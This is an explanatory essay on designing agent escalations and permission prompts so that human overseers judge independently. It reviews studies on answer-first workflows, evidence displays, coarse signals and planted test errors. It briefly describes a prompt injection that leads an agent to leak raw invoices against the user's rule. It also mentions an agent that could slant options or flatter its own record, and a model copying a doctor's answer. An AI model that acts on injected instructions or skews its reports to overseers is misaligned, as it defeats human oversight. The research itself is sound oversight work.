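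3. She chooses A, B or "no view yet", and the system saves her choice.
4. The system reveals the recommendation and the reason for it.
5. She keeps her answer or changes it.
6. The system acts on her final answer and keeps a record of both.

### What each answer is for

The answer the human gives before seeing the recommendation provides the independent information. In the earlier example, where the recommendation is right 60% of the time, her first answer provides the full 0.27 bits, compared with 0.09 if she sees the recommendation first and approves half the cases automatically. Her first answer still isn't completely independent, because the agent chose which files to show her.

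The human's final answer is usually better than her first, because by then she can use the agent's work as well as her own. Suppose she and the agent are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Then they are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and they disagree in 32%. If she settled the disagreements by tossing a coin, the right migration would still run only 80% of the time. If she looks again and settles nine out of ten disagreements correctly, the figure rises to 93%.

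The gain therefore comes from what she does after a disagreement. If she picked B because of the delivery company, for example, she can see from the agent's reason for preferring A what the agent has missed.

### Good first answers, worse final ones

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) based two experiments on RisCanvi, software that predicts reoffending for prisons in Catalonia. Officials there see the software's assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

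In the first experiment, 150 people judged the defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. On that last case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards.

The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% the other group had reached when doing the same. Only ten of the 74 people adopted the AI's verdict outright, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

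The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the AI was wrong, first answers were again closer to what the statements suggested. But once everyone had seen the AI's assessments, 31.3% of people who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. Asking first produced better evidence but not better decisions, and a system that stored only the final answers would have lost that evidence.

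Specialists who answer first can be too reluctant to change their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight gave their own diagnoses first. Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, although about 20 times that many conflicted with the AI's.

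The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray, so comparing how often radiologists reported them helps measure the flag's effect. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it. The difference was 11 points among those who answered before seeing the flags, and the flag can explain little of it because they hardly revised their answers. The flag's effect on the other group was therefore probably closer to 13 points (24 minus 11) than to 24.

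Final accuracy was almost the same, at 91% when the AI was shown first and 90% when the radiologists answered first. The AI alone reached 94%. When a radiologist and the AI disagree about whether a finding is present, exactly one of them is right, and these figures imply that it was the AI about two thirds of the time. The radiologists who answered first therefore passed up many useful corrections. Some of their "errors" may be differences of opinion, though, because the correct answers came from a majority vote among other radiologists, who often disagreed.

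### Cognitive forcing

Asking for an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were based on the right ingredient. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. In two simpler designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

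When the AI was wrong, people named the right ingredient in 27% of answers under the forcing designs and 8% under the simpler designs. People without any AI did so in 49%. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same under the forcing designs (57%) as under the simpler ones (56%), so people using the forcing designs must also have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

The final answers still became a little more informative. Agreement with the AI about the ingredient fell from 64% to 48% when the AI was wrong, and from roughly 72% to 67% when it was right, so the likelihood ratio of an agreement rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. The three forcing designs did about equally well. If only the final answer matters, this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. But answering first also records what people thought before they saw the suggestion, which a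 wait does not.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves choose the right ingredient by a similar amount. The share of answers with the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the half who enjoyed such thinking more and from 9% to 26% in the other half. A fully correct answer also required the best replacement, and the share of these rose from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the increase could be chance. Taken alone, the results for fully correct answers would suggest that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard.

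Users liked the forcing designs less and rated them as more complex. The people who most enjoyed thinking gained the most from these designs, but they also trusted and liked them less than the simpler ones. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work. Consulting an AI can easily seem like extra work to people who have already made up their minds.

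### Tests with language models

A more recent trial used a language model and had better results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Some saw the diagnoses of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The others first answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's diagnoses with a comparison of the two views, and could revise their answers.

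The doctors who answered first scored 75% at first and 82% after revising. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, but the three-point gap could be due to chance. They did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. Among doctors who answered first, the score for these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12. These doctors revised far more readily than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because the AI discussed their reasoning instead of only displaying a flag.

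Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could copy the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received the doctor's answer first, compared with 3% when it did not. It did this despite being instructed to ignore that answer, so the agent in the migration example has to settle on its recommendation before it asks the developer anything.

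GPT-4 was already an old model when the doctors took part in the winter of 2024–25. A better model should make more useful corrections, which strengthens the case for a second step. With a better model, the human's first answer is just as independent but less likely to be the right one to act on.

The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's view of it also matters outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading the description, then again after seeing customer reviews and after seeing an AI summary of reviews, in either order. The summary influenced ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People said the reviews were more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more. This supports showing the developer the files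 before the agent's conclusion. The study doesn't separate the effect of reading the evidence first from the effect of stating an opinion first, because everyone gave a rating at every stage.

### Fingerprints and prostate biopsies

Forensic science has a similar workflow. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that Mayfield's prints had led examiners to see details in the Madrid print that weren't there.

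Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to prevent this. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and documents its features before seeing the suspect's sample. She can revise her notes afterwards, but only within limits, and the file must show any changes. The suspect's sample is essential evidence, so the procedure delays it instead of withholding it. An agent's analysis may be just as useful to the developer, and she can keep her own reading of the evidence by recording it before she sees the analysis.

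Pathologists who use Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in images of prostate biopsies, also review the image first. The software gives the most suspicious location on an image "after initial diagnostic review" by the pathologist, according to the American medical regulator's authorisation text, reproduced by Innolitics. Under the same text, pathologists should not use the software's output as the primary diagnosis.

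CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021) reports that 16 pathologists examined 527 images, 171 of them with cancer, in the study behind the authorisation. The FDA found that the software improved cancer detection by 7.3% on average compared with the pathologists' unassisted readings, and had no effect on how they read benign images. Part of this improvement may have come from looking at the images a second time, which can help even without software.

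It is less clear whether pathologists have to record their first answer in everyday use. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, reports that pathologists had to enter "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" in an electronic case-report form before the assisted reading. It argues that "absent that record, the delay is a courtesy", which busy workplaces will soon drop. This is a good argument for saving the first answer, but clinical studies use case-report forms to collect data, so the requirement may have applied only to the study.

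Another prostate product, Galen Second Read, takes up less of the pathologist's time. It checks images that the pathologist has already diagnosed as benign and flags those that probably contain cancer, according to the authorisation text that Innolitics reproduces. A coding agent could similarly interrupt the developer a second time only if her first answer differs from its recommendation. With the 80% figures above, she would see a second screen in about a third of cases. But nobody would look again at the 4% of cases in which she and the agent are both wrong.

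### Careless and stubborn first answers

A developer who knows she can revise her first answer may click anything to see the recommendation. Suppose half of her first answers are random clicks and she is right 80% of the time on the rest. If the recommendation is right 60% of the time, her first answers carry only 0.06 bits of information on average. That is less than the 0.09 bits under automatic approval, because random clicks make her overrides less informative as well as her approvals. If she chose "no view yet" instead of clicking at random, the average would rise to 0.13 bits.

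Careless answers are hard to recognise. In the veterinary experiment, each radiologist also estimated how likely each finding was, using a slider that started at 0%. About three quarters of the estimates stayed at 0%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so many of these zeros were probably sincere, but Fogliato and colleagues couldn't distinguish them from untouched sliders. A form for first answers should therefore start with nothing selected.

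The opposite danger is that people become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they switched (an odds ratio of 0.58). The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so confident people weren't holding out merely because they were right more often. However, there were only 27 participants, and confident people may be just as stubborn when they haven't written down an answer first.

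Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should make the final decision when the human and the AI disagree. A second developer who saw both answers without knowing whose they were would have no earlier answer of their own to defend. This would be too much work for every disagreement about a variable name, but reasonable for a migration that could stop deliveries.

### Thirty seconds, forty times a day

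The experiments give no consistent figure for the extra time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but individuals varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

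A coding question is usually much quicker. Suppose answering first takes the developer 30 extra seconds and she receives 40 escalations a day. Doing it every time adds 20 minutes to her day, or five minutes if she does it for a random quarter of the questions.

| | Every escalation | A random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per day | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Extra time in 20 working days | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
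| First answers in 20 working days | 800 | 200 |
| Margin of error if she agrees with the agent 80% of the time | ±3 points | ±6 points |

Asking for her answer first on only a quarter of the questions is a more efficient way to learn how she judges in general, including how often she approves automatically, because asking first on all of them takes four times the effort and only halves the margin of error. But the agent's recommendation may still influence her answers to the other 30 questions each day.

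Whether answering first is worth the 30 seconds depends on how long a mistake takes to fix. If the wrong migration takes an hour to repair, answering first saves time overall when it prevents more than one mistake in 120 questions. If a mistake takes one minute to fix, answering first would have to prevent more than one mistake in every two questions, which is impossible when the agent is already right 80% of the time.

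A sensible rule would be to ask for her answer first on every decision that is hard to reverse, and on a random quarter of the rest. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where a model predicts that it will substantially improve the decision. That should save more time, but the first answers would then come from unusual cases and be a poor guide to how she handles ordinary ones. The random quarter avoids this problem as long as the program picks the cases at random and the agent has no influence over the choice. She will still notice when the recommendation is missing, and may think harder about those ten questions than about the other thirty.

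## Escalations that inform without picking an answer

An agent can also leave out its preference and share only the supporting information, such as the options it found, the evidence on each, or the likely effects of an action. The developer then decides once, without the second screen that answering first requires. She has no recommendation to copy, but the agent still chooses most of what she reads.

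### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. In an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Yet most AI decision aids work like Bluster, so a person who disagrees with the recommendation gets no help examining her own idea.

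Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, usually makes no recommendation. The software narrows the options to the likely ones without ranking them. It then finds the evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine, and leaves the person to weigh it. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the software highlights three. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

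The evidence against an option may be the most useful part of an escalation. Miller cites research on trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for signs that it was wrong. A developer who likes Migration A at first glance needs to hear how A could fail, but an agent defending A has little reason to tell her.

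Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that come up rarely, and expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Two experiments have tested the idea, with conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that showing evidence for and against each answer made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than showing a recommendation did. It also made them slightly more likely to rely on the AI too little.

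Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

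| What people saw | Average error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' errors did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't prove that evaluative AI did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. People may have had little to learn from the AI, whose own error was 0.178. Another possible reason is that only 63% of the people with buttons opened both kinds of evidence every time.

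Kornowicz also asked people to describe how they had decided. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the facts on average, compared with 2.0 for those who saw only the AI's probability and 1.6 for those with evaluative AI. Removing the verdict therefore doesn't seem to have made people rely more on their own reading. The evidence shown by evaluative AI also came from the AI's calculation, as bars showing how strongly each fact raised or lowered its estimate. Anyone who compared the two sets of bars could guess which way the estimate leaned.

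### One recommendation or a short list?

A short, unranked list gives the developer the options but leaves her to compare them. This works well for some tasks. *Should I stay or should I show?* used data from experiments in which people sorted blurry photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right about 77% of the time, and people who saw a list designed to include the right category 95% of the time were right about 85% of the time. But checking whether a category fits a photograph is much easier than checking whether a treatment suits a patient.

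The best evidence on treatments favours keeping the single recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI looked up 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Across 6,928 past patients, its choices appeared better than those of the original doctors, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

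The researchers then gave 228 American intensive care physicians four to six complex written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Every physician decided one case without AI. On the others, one group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

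| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between showing physicians a recommended treatment and showing them options to avoid. The recommendation's lead over showing options to consider (p = 0.14) and over no AI (p = 0.08) could be chance. Still, physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, so they can't simply have been copying it.

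Physicians seem to have adapted the advice. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different drug plan. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than ones further away. In one case, the recommendation raised by 24 percentage points the share of physicians who chose to give a drug only if fluids failed, although the AI couldn't suggest conditional plans. Physicians who saw options to consider were less discerning. They picked a treatment from the poor lists 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians.

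After each case, physicians reported how the AI had influenced them, which may help explain why a single recommendation worked better. Those who saw one were more likely to say that the AI gave them a first plan and that it made them second-guess their own. They were also more likely to say that it made them reassess the patient, but that difference could be chance. In written comments, seven physicians said the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Six complained of confusing or conflicting options, and five of them had seen a list of options to consider. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that the lists drew attention away from the patient. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of comments rather than a measurement of attention.

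The result may not carry over to coding agents. The physicians were specialists judging advice that was usually wrong, and the researchers deliberately left out simple cases. They measured agreement with experts rather than patient survival, and added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data. A developer who can only choose A or B also has no neighbouring option to move to. If she could type "A, but keep the old field for a week", she could adapt the agent's proposal as the physicians did.

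The lists weren't neutral either, because the AI chose what went on them. When the AI gave a single recommendation, physicians picked that treatment 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without AI. When it gave a list of options to consider, they picked one of those treatments 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6%. The recommendation therefore led about 20% of the physicians who would otherwise have chosen something else to pick the AI's treatment, and the list led about 27% to pick one of its options. The experiment compares two ways of giving an AI's opinion, and has no group that saw facts without a suggested treatment.

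Facts alone can suggest an option. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) divide an AI's display into pieces of information that can each affect a person's reasoning. They observed six intensive care teams, then had 25 physicians think aloud while treating written sepsis cases. The displays used eight kinds of cue, including a patient's unusual features, a risk score, and how often other doctors had chosen a treatment. Different cues helped at different points, for example by resolving contradictory findings or bringing an alternative to mind. The researchers count the mere mention of a treatment as a cue, and note that the most common choice among other doctors can work as a recommendation without being labeled as one. In the same way, an agent that writes "seven of this project's last eight migrations were gradual" gives the developer both a useful fact and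 a strong hint to choose B.

### How many options are worth reading?

A longer list is more likely to contain what the developer wants but takes longer to read. Economists analyse this kind of trade-off with rational inattention, the theory that people have limited attention and direct it where it brings the most benefit. They often measure the information a person absorbs in bits, the unit used earlier for the developer's answers.

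*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* applies the theory to shopping. A customer describes what she wants, the AI shows her n products, and she picks the best one. Describing her wishes more precisely costs her more effort. Reading the list costs her

λ × log n,

where λ is how costly she finds searching. Every doubling of the list therefore adds the same cost.

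How much a shopper should describe what she wants, and how much she should search a list of products, depends on how the AI builds the list. If the AI draws products at random, weighted by its estimate of how likely she is to want each one, it can be best for her to describe some of her wishes and choose among several products. If the AI can shift its choices towards her description by the right amount, and products have many features, she should rely on either describing or searching, whichever takes her less effort.

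This suggests that an agent should ask about the developer's preferences when she can state them easily, and show her plans when she can't but would recognise a good one. Suppose the right migration depends on three yes-or-no preferences that the agent doesn't know. A list that covers every combination needs eight options, and each preference she states halves the list. If stating a preference takes her ten seconds, and comparing twice as many options takes her an extra minute, the agent should ask about the preferences.

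The model understates the drawbacks of long lists. In the model, reading eight options takes only three times as much effort as reading two, and the customer always recognises the best product. In practice, a developer who compares eight migrations may miss the one that breaks deliveries.

### Giving a less precise signal

An AI could make its estimate less precise instead of hiding it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) divide an AI's scores into a few broad groups and tell people only which group a case is in.

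Giving people less information can improve their decisions if they give the AI too little weight. Suppose a lender should approve any loan with at least a 50% chance of repayment, but a cautious loan officer approves only if the AI puts the chance at 65% or more. She wrongly rejects every loan that scores between 50% and 65%. If she sees only that the score is above 50%, and scores are evenly spread between 50% and 100%, the average chance in that group is 75%, so she approves them all.

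Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best dividing line is roughly where someone who knew only the AI's score would change her decision. This holds when small changes to the line barely affect who follows the message and the people who follow it are similar to those who don't. If both mistakes are equally bad, the line is at 50%. In the earlier example where running A wrongly was four times as bad as running B wrongly, it would be at 80%.

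Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists, who judged real applications whose outcomes were known. The specialists made the right decision 74% of the time when they learned only whether the score was above or below 50, compared with about 70% when they saw the exact probability and 68% without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than when they saw the exact probability. Dividing the scores at 30 or 70 gave no such benefit. The approach may not work everywhere, as Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no advantage in coarser signals over exact ones.

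The more serious problem for escalations is that the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. They would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. A message that the score is above 50 is a recommendation to approve, and it worked because people followed it more often than they followed a number. If the developer knows about the delivery company, "A scores above 50%" would suppress the knowledge the agent needs. A coarse signal is safer if it doesn't favour an option, for example "this is hard to undo" or "the code doesn't settle this".

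### Learning when to help

Help could also appear only when it is likely to improve the decision. *Should I stay or should I show?* defines the value of showing help on a case x as

r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the chance that people get the case wrong without help and r₁ is the chance with it. If the system may help on only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest positive values. It can estimate these values by having different people judge the same cases with and without help.

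The rule is most useful when seeing the AI's answer often makes people less accurate. When people had to spot fraudulent emails, always showing the AI's answer lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while a learned rule that showed it on at most 30% of emails raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing the answer on the most uncertain cases never did better than always hiding it, because the hardest cases aren't necessarily the ones where the answer helps.

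The paper then reports two experiments with 545 people, comparing the learned rule with letting people ask for help themselves. With the blurry photographs, accuracy was 80% under the rule and 77% when people asked for help themselves. With the emails, there was no significant difference (82% and 83%). On comparable emails, people's answers matched the AI's 96% of the time when they had asked to see the AI's answer and 85% of the time when it appeared unasked. A button labelled "show the agent's recommendation" may therefore do little to protect independent judgement, because the people who press it will mostly copy what they see.

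A single developer doesn't answer enough questions to train such a rule, though a company with many users might have enough data. The rule also optimizes only for correct decisions, not for what the agent could learn from the overseer's own answer.

### Showing what an action would do

A permission request always reveals which action the agent wants to take, but it can also tell the overseer more about what she is approving. Suppose a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

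Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers requests like this on four screens, with 240 decisions per screen. The first was the conventional prompt with its short description. The second added the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth organised the same facts as the third around what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but included no judgement about whether this broke the rules.

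| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 0.47 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 0.33 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 0.20 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 0.10 |

(The last column is a calculation from the approval rates, using the earlier model of automatic approval.)

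Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Adding facts accounted for 22.5 of those points and organising them for 8.3. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the benefit of organising the facts was 7.9 points, with a range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Adding facts clearly looks worthwhile, while organising them is promising but unproven. Organising them seemed to save a few seconds compared with the log. When the problem ran through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the organised screen.

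The approval rates fit the earlier model well. A rejection has a likelihood ratio between 5.4 and 5.7 on every screen, while the ratio for an approval rises from 1.7 to 3.6. We would expect this if people judged about equally well on all four screens when they formed a judgement, and gave fewer automatic approvals on the better screens. But α also includes attentive people whom the short description misled. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, the average answer provides 0.13 bits of information on the first screen and 0.30 on the last.

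The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. In a real job with few bad requests, people might soon stop reading the longer screen. The screen depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, this software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave an inconclusive result for six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident summary could mislead people, which they haven't yet tested.

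Two features of their design would suit any escalation. The facts come from a record of what the agent did, so the agent can't describe its own actions in a flattering way. The screen also shows when evidence is missing. A request to run migration A could show that the migration will delete the old address field, and that the search for software using the field covered only the shop's own code. The second fact might well remind the developer of the delivery company.

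### Three versions of the database question

The agent could put its question to the developer in any of these ways, none of which marks a preferred answer:

1. Evidence for and against: "Migration A finishes in one step, but takes the shop offline for about ten minutes and immediately breaks any outside software that reads the old field. Migration B avoids both problems for a week, but leaves extra code to maintain. Which should I run?"
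2. A short list: "I can move the addresses in one step, move them gradually, or move them in one step and keep a copy of the old field for a week. Which do you want, or would you prefer something else?"
3. The missing facts: "Does any software outside this project read the address field? Can the shop be offline for ten minutes tonight?"

The first version takes the longest to read, but it gives the developer reasons to check against what she knows. The second is quicker and offers a compromise, but she has to work out what could go wrong. The third takes the least effort because she only has to report what she knows, and the agent determines which migration follows.

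The versions also differ in how much information her reply gives the agent. The agent starts out 80% confident in A. If it marked A as recommended and the developer approved half of such questions automatically, her reply would carry 0.06 bits. If she compares A and B herself and is right 80% of the time, it carries 0.18 bits. If the first version's warning about outside software raises her accuracy to 95%, it carries 0.49 bits. If the agent's only doubt is whether outside software reads the field, and she knows, her reply to the third version removes all the agent's uncertainty, which is 0.72 bits.

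The third version's weakness is that the agent must already know which facts it is missing. If the real problem is a tax report that needs the old address format, neither question will reveal it, and she may not realise that her two short answers will determine how the data moves. The agent can reduce this risk by saying which migration it will run for each answer and inviting her to add anything it has missed. For a decision that is hard to undo, the first version is safer unless the agent is confident that it is asking about the right facts.

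All three versions still influence her answer. In the first, the agent could list four advantages of A and one of B, which would in effect recommend A. It could also put its preferred option first every time. Shuffling the options would prevent this, as long as the program that displays the question does it, not the agent. In the second, she may never think of keeping a copy of the old field if the agent leaves that option out. The choice of options and facts is harder to control than their order, so the form should always let her give an answer that the agent didn't offer.

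## Measuring whether answers still carry information

Suppose the developer accepted 95% of the agent's recommendations last month. The agent may be very good. If it is right 99% of the time, and she judges every case and gets 96% of them right, the two will agree in 95% of cases. But she could also accept 95% of recommendations from an agent that is right only 60% of the time, if she approves 89% of them without judging them and judges the rest with 80% accuracy. The likelihood ratio of her approval, which is how many times as likely she is to approve a right recommendation as a wrong one, would be 24 with the good agent and 1.07 with the poor one.

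The same doubt applies to VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) discusses an external audit's finding that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The high rate may reflect justified trust in the tool, or officers may not be judging for themselves.

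Frequent disagreement doesn't prove independent judgement either, since someone who clicks at random between two options will override the recommendation half the time. To find out how much information an approval carries, we need to know what people answer without the recommendation, or what they do when it is wrong.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

The most direct test compares the developer's answers with and without the recommendation:

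1. The system stores the agent's recommendation before asking, as it does when the developer answers first.
2. The program that displays the question hides the recommendation on a random quarter of questions, where the developer sees only the options and evidence, and shows it on the rest.
3. After a few weeks, the program counts how often her choice differed from the stored recommendation in each group.

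Suppose she chose another option in 44% of the hidden cases and 22% of the shown ones. In the earlier model, people override only when they form a judgement, so the rate with the recommendation shown is (1−α) times the rate with it hidden. This gives

α = 1 − 22/44 = 0.5.

This measurement doesn't require knowing which migration was right, or how accurate the agent and the developer are. If the developer already answers first on a random quarter of questions, as in the previous design, those first answers can serve as the hidden cases and no extra work is needed.

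At 40 escalations a day, it takes ten working days to collect 100 hidden cases and 300 shown ones. The hidden rate of 44% then has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Allowing for chance in both groups, the 95% range for α runs from 0.32 to 0.63. This range rules out a developer who judges every case and one who judges none, but not much more.

| Hidden cases | Shown cases | Other option chosen (hidden, shown) | Estimate of α | 95% range |
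|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 44%, 22% | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.63 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 44%, 22% | 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 100 | 300 | 10%, 5% | 0.5 | −0.08 to 0.77 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 10%, 5% | 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

The bottom half of the table is closer to what a good agent would produce. When the developer rarely disagrees with the agent even without seeing its answer, we learn almost nothing about α from 100 hidden cases. A company could pool the answers of many developers, but it would learn only their average α.

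More data won't correct the estimate if hiding the recommendation changes how she works. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, and she approves half of its recommendations automatically and gets 80% of the rest right. She should disagree with the agent in 26% of cases when its recommendation is hidden and 13% when it is shown. But if she checks more carefully when the label is missing, and gets 90% of those cases right, she will disagree in only 18% of them. The estimate of α then falls from 0.5 to 0.28, which makes her seem more attentive than she is.

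The test also measures only the effect of the recommendation, not of anything else the agent chose to show. If she relies on the agent's code comment in half of all cases, whether or not she sees a recommendation, she might disagree 22% of the time in both groups. The estimated effect would then be zero, even though half of her answers repeat the comment.

A high α doesn't prove that the overseer is careless. The careful developer who studied every case but always deferred to a 90% recommendation would have an α of 1. We also can't tell from α which cases an overseer skips. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the test would give 0.53 for the overseer who skips the hard ones and 0.47 for the one who skips the easy ones. These values are nearly the same, but the answers of the overseer who skips the hard cases carry far more information.

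### Planting known errors

Hiding the recommendation doesn't work for permission requests, because the request itself reveals what the agent wants to do. But a designer can test whether the overseer notices a bad one:

1. The designer prepares some requests that are certainly wrong, such as a migration that deletes a field still in use, and some that are certainly fine.
2. The program mixes them in with real requests at unpredictable times, and makes sure that nothing runs whatever the overseer answers.
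3. It records how many of each kind she approves.
4. Soon afterwards, it tells her which requests were tests and which errors she missed.

Airport security has used this method for years. According to EDPS, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners check, then gives each screener immediate feedback. The tests therefore both measure screeners' alertness and help maintain it.

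Planted errors allow the likelihood ratios to be measured directly, provided the test also records answers to good requests. If the developer approves 90% of the good requests and 60% of the bad ones, an approval favours "good" by a ratio of 1.5 and a rejection favours "bad" by a ratio of 4. The share of errors caught isn't enough to show how well someone is judging. Someone who catches 40% of them may be approving half the requests unread and judging the rest with 80% accuracy, which would mean rejecting 10% of good requests. They may instead be approving a fifth unread and deciding the rest at random, which would mean rejecting 40% of good requests. Anthropic's study of planted commands reported only how testers handled dangerous ones.

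A single person's score will be rough. If she catches eight of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

The tests may also change the developer's behaviour. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the program adds ten planted errors per 1,000. About ten out of 11 bad requests are then tests, and if she gets feedback on them, she has a much better reason to check. The extra checking is good for safety, but her score no longer shows how carefully she would check without the tests. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if a designer has to invent them.

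Planted tests also carry some risk of losing the human's trust. She should know in advance that tests will happen, though not when. The surrounding program should plant them so that the agent never has to deceive her. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular planted anomalies only where they won't harm the operators' performance or affect the people whose cases they decide.

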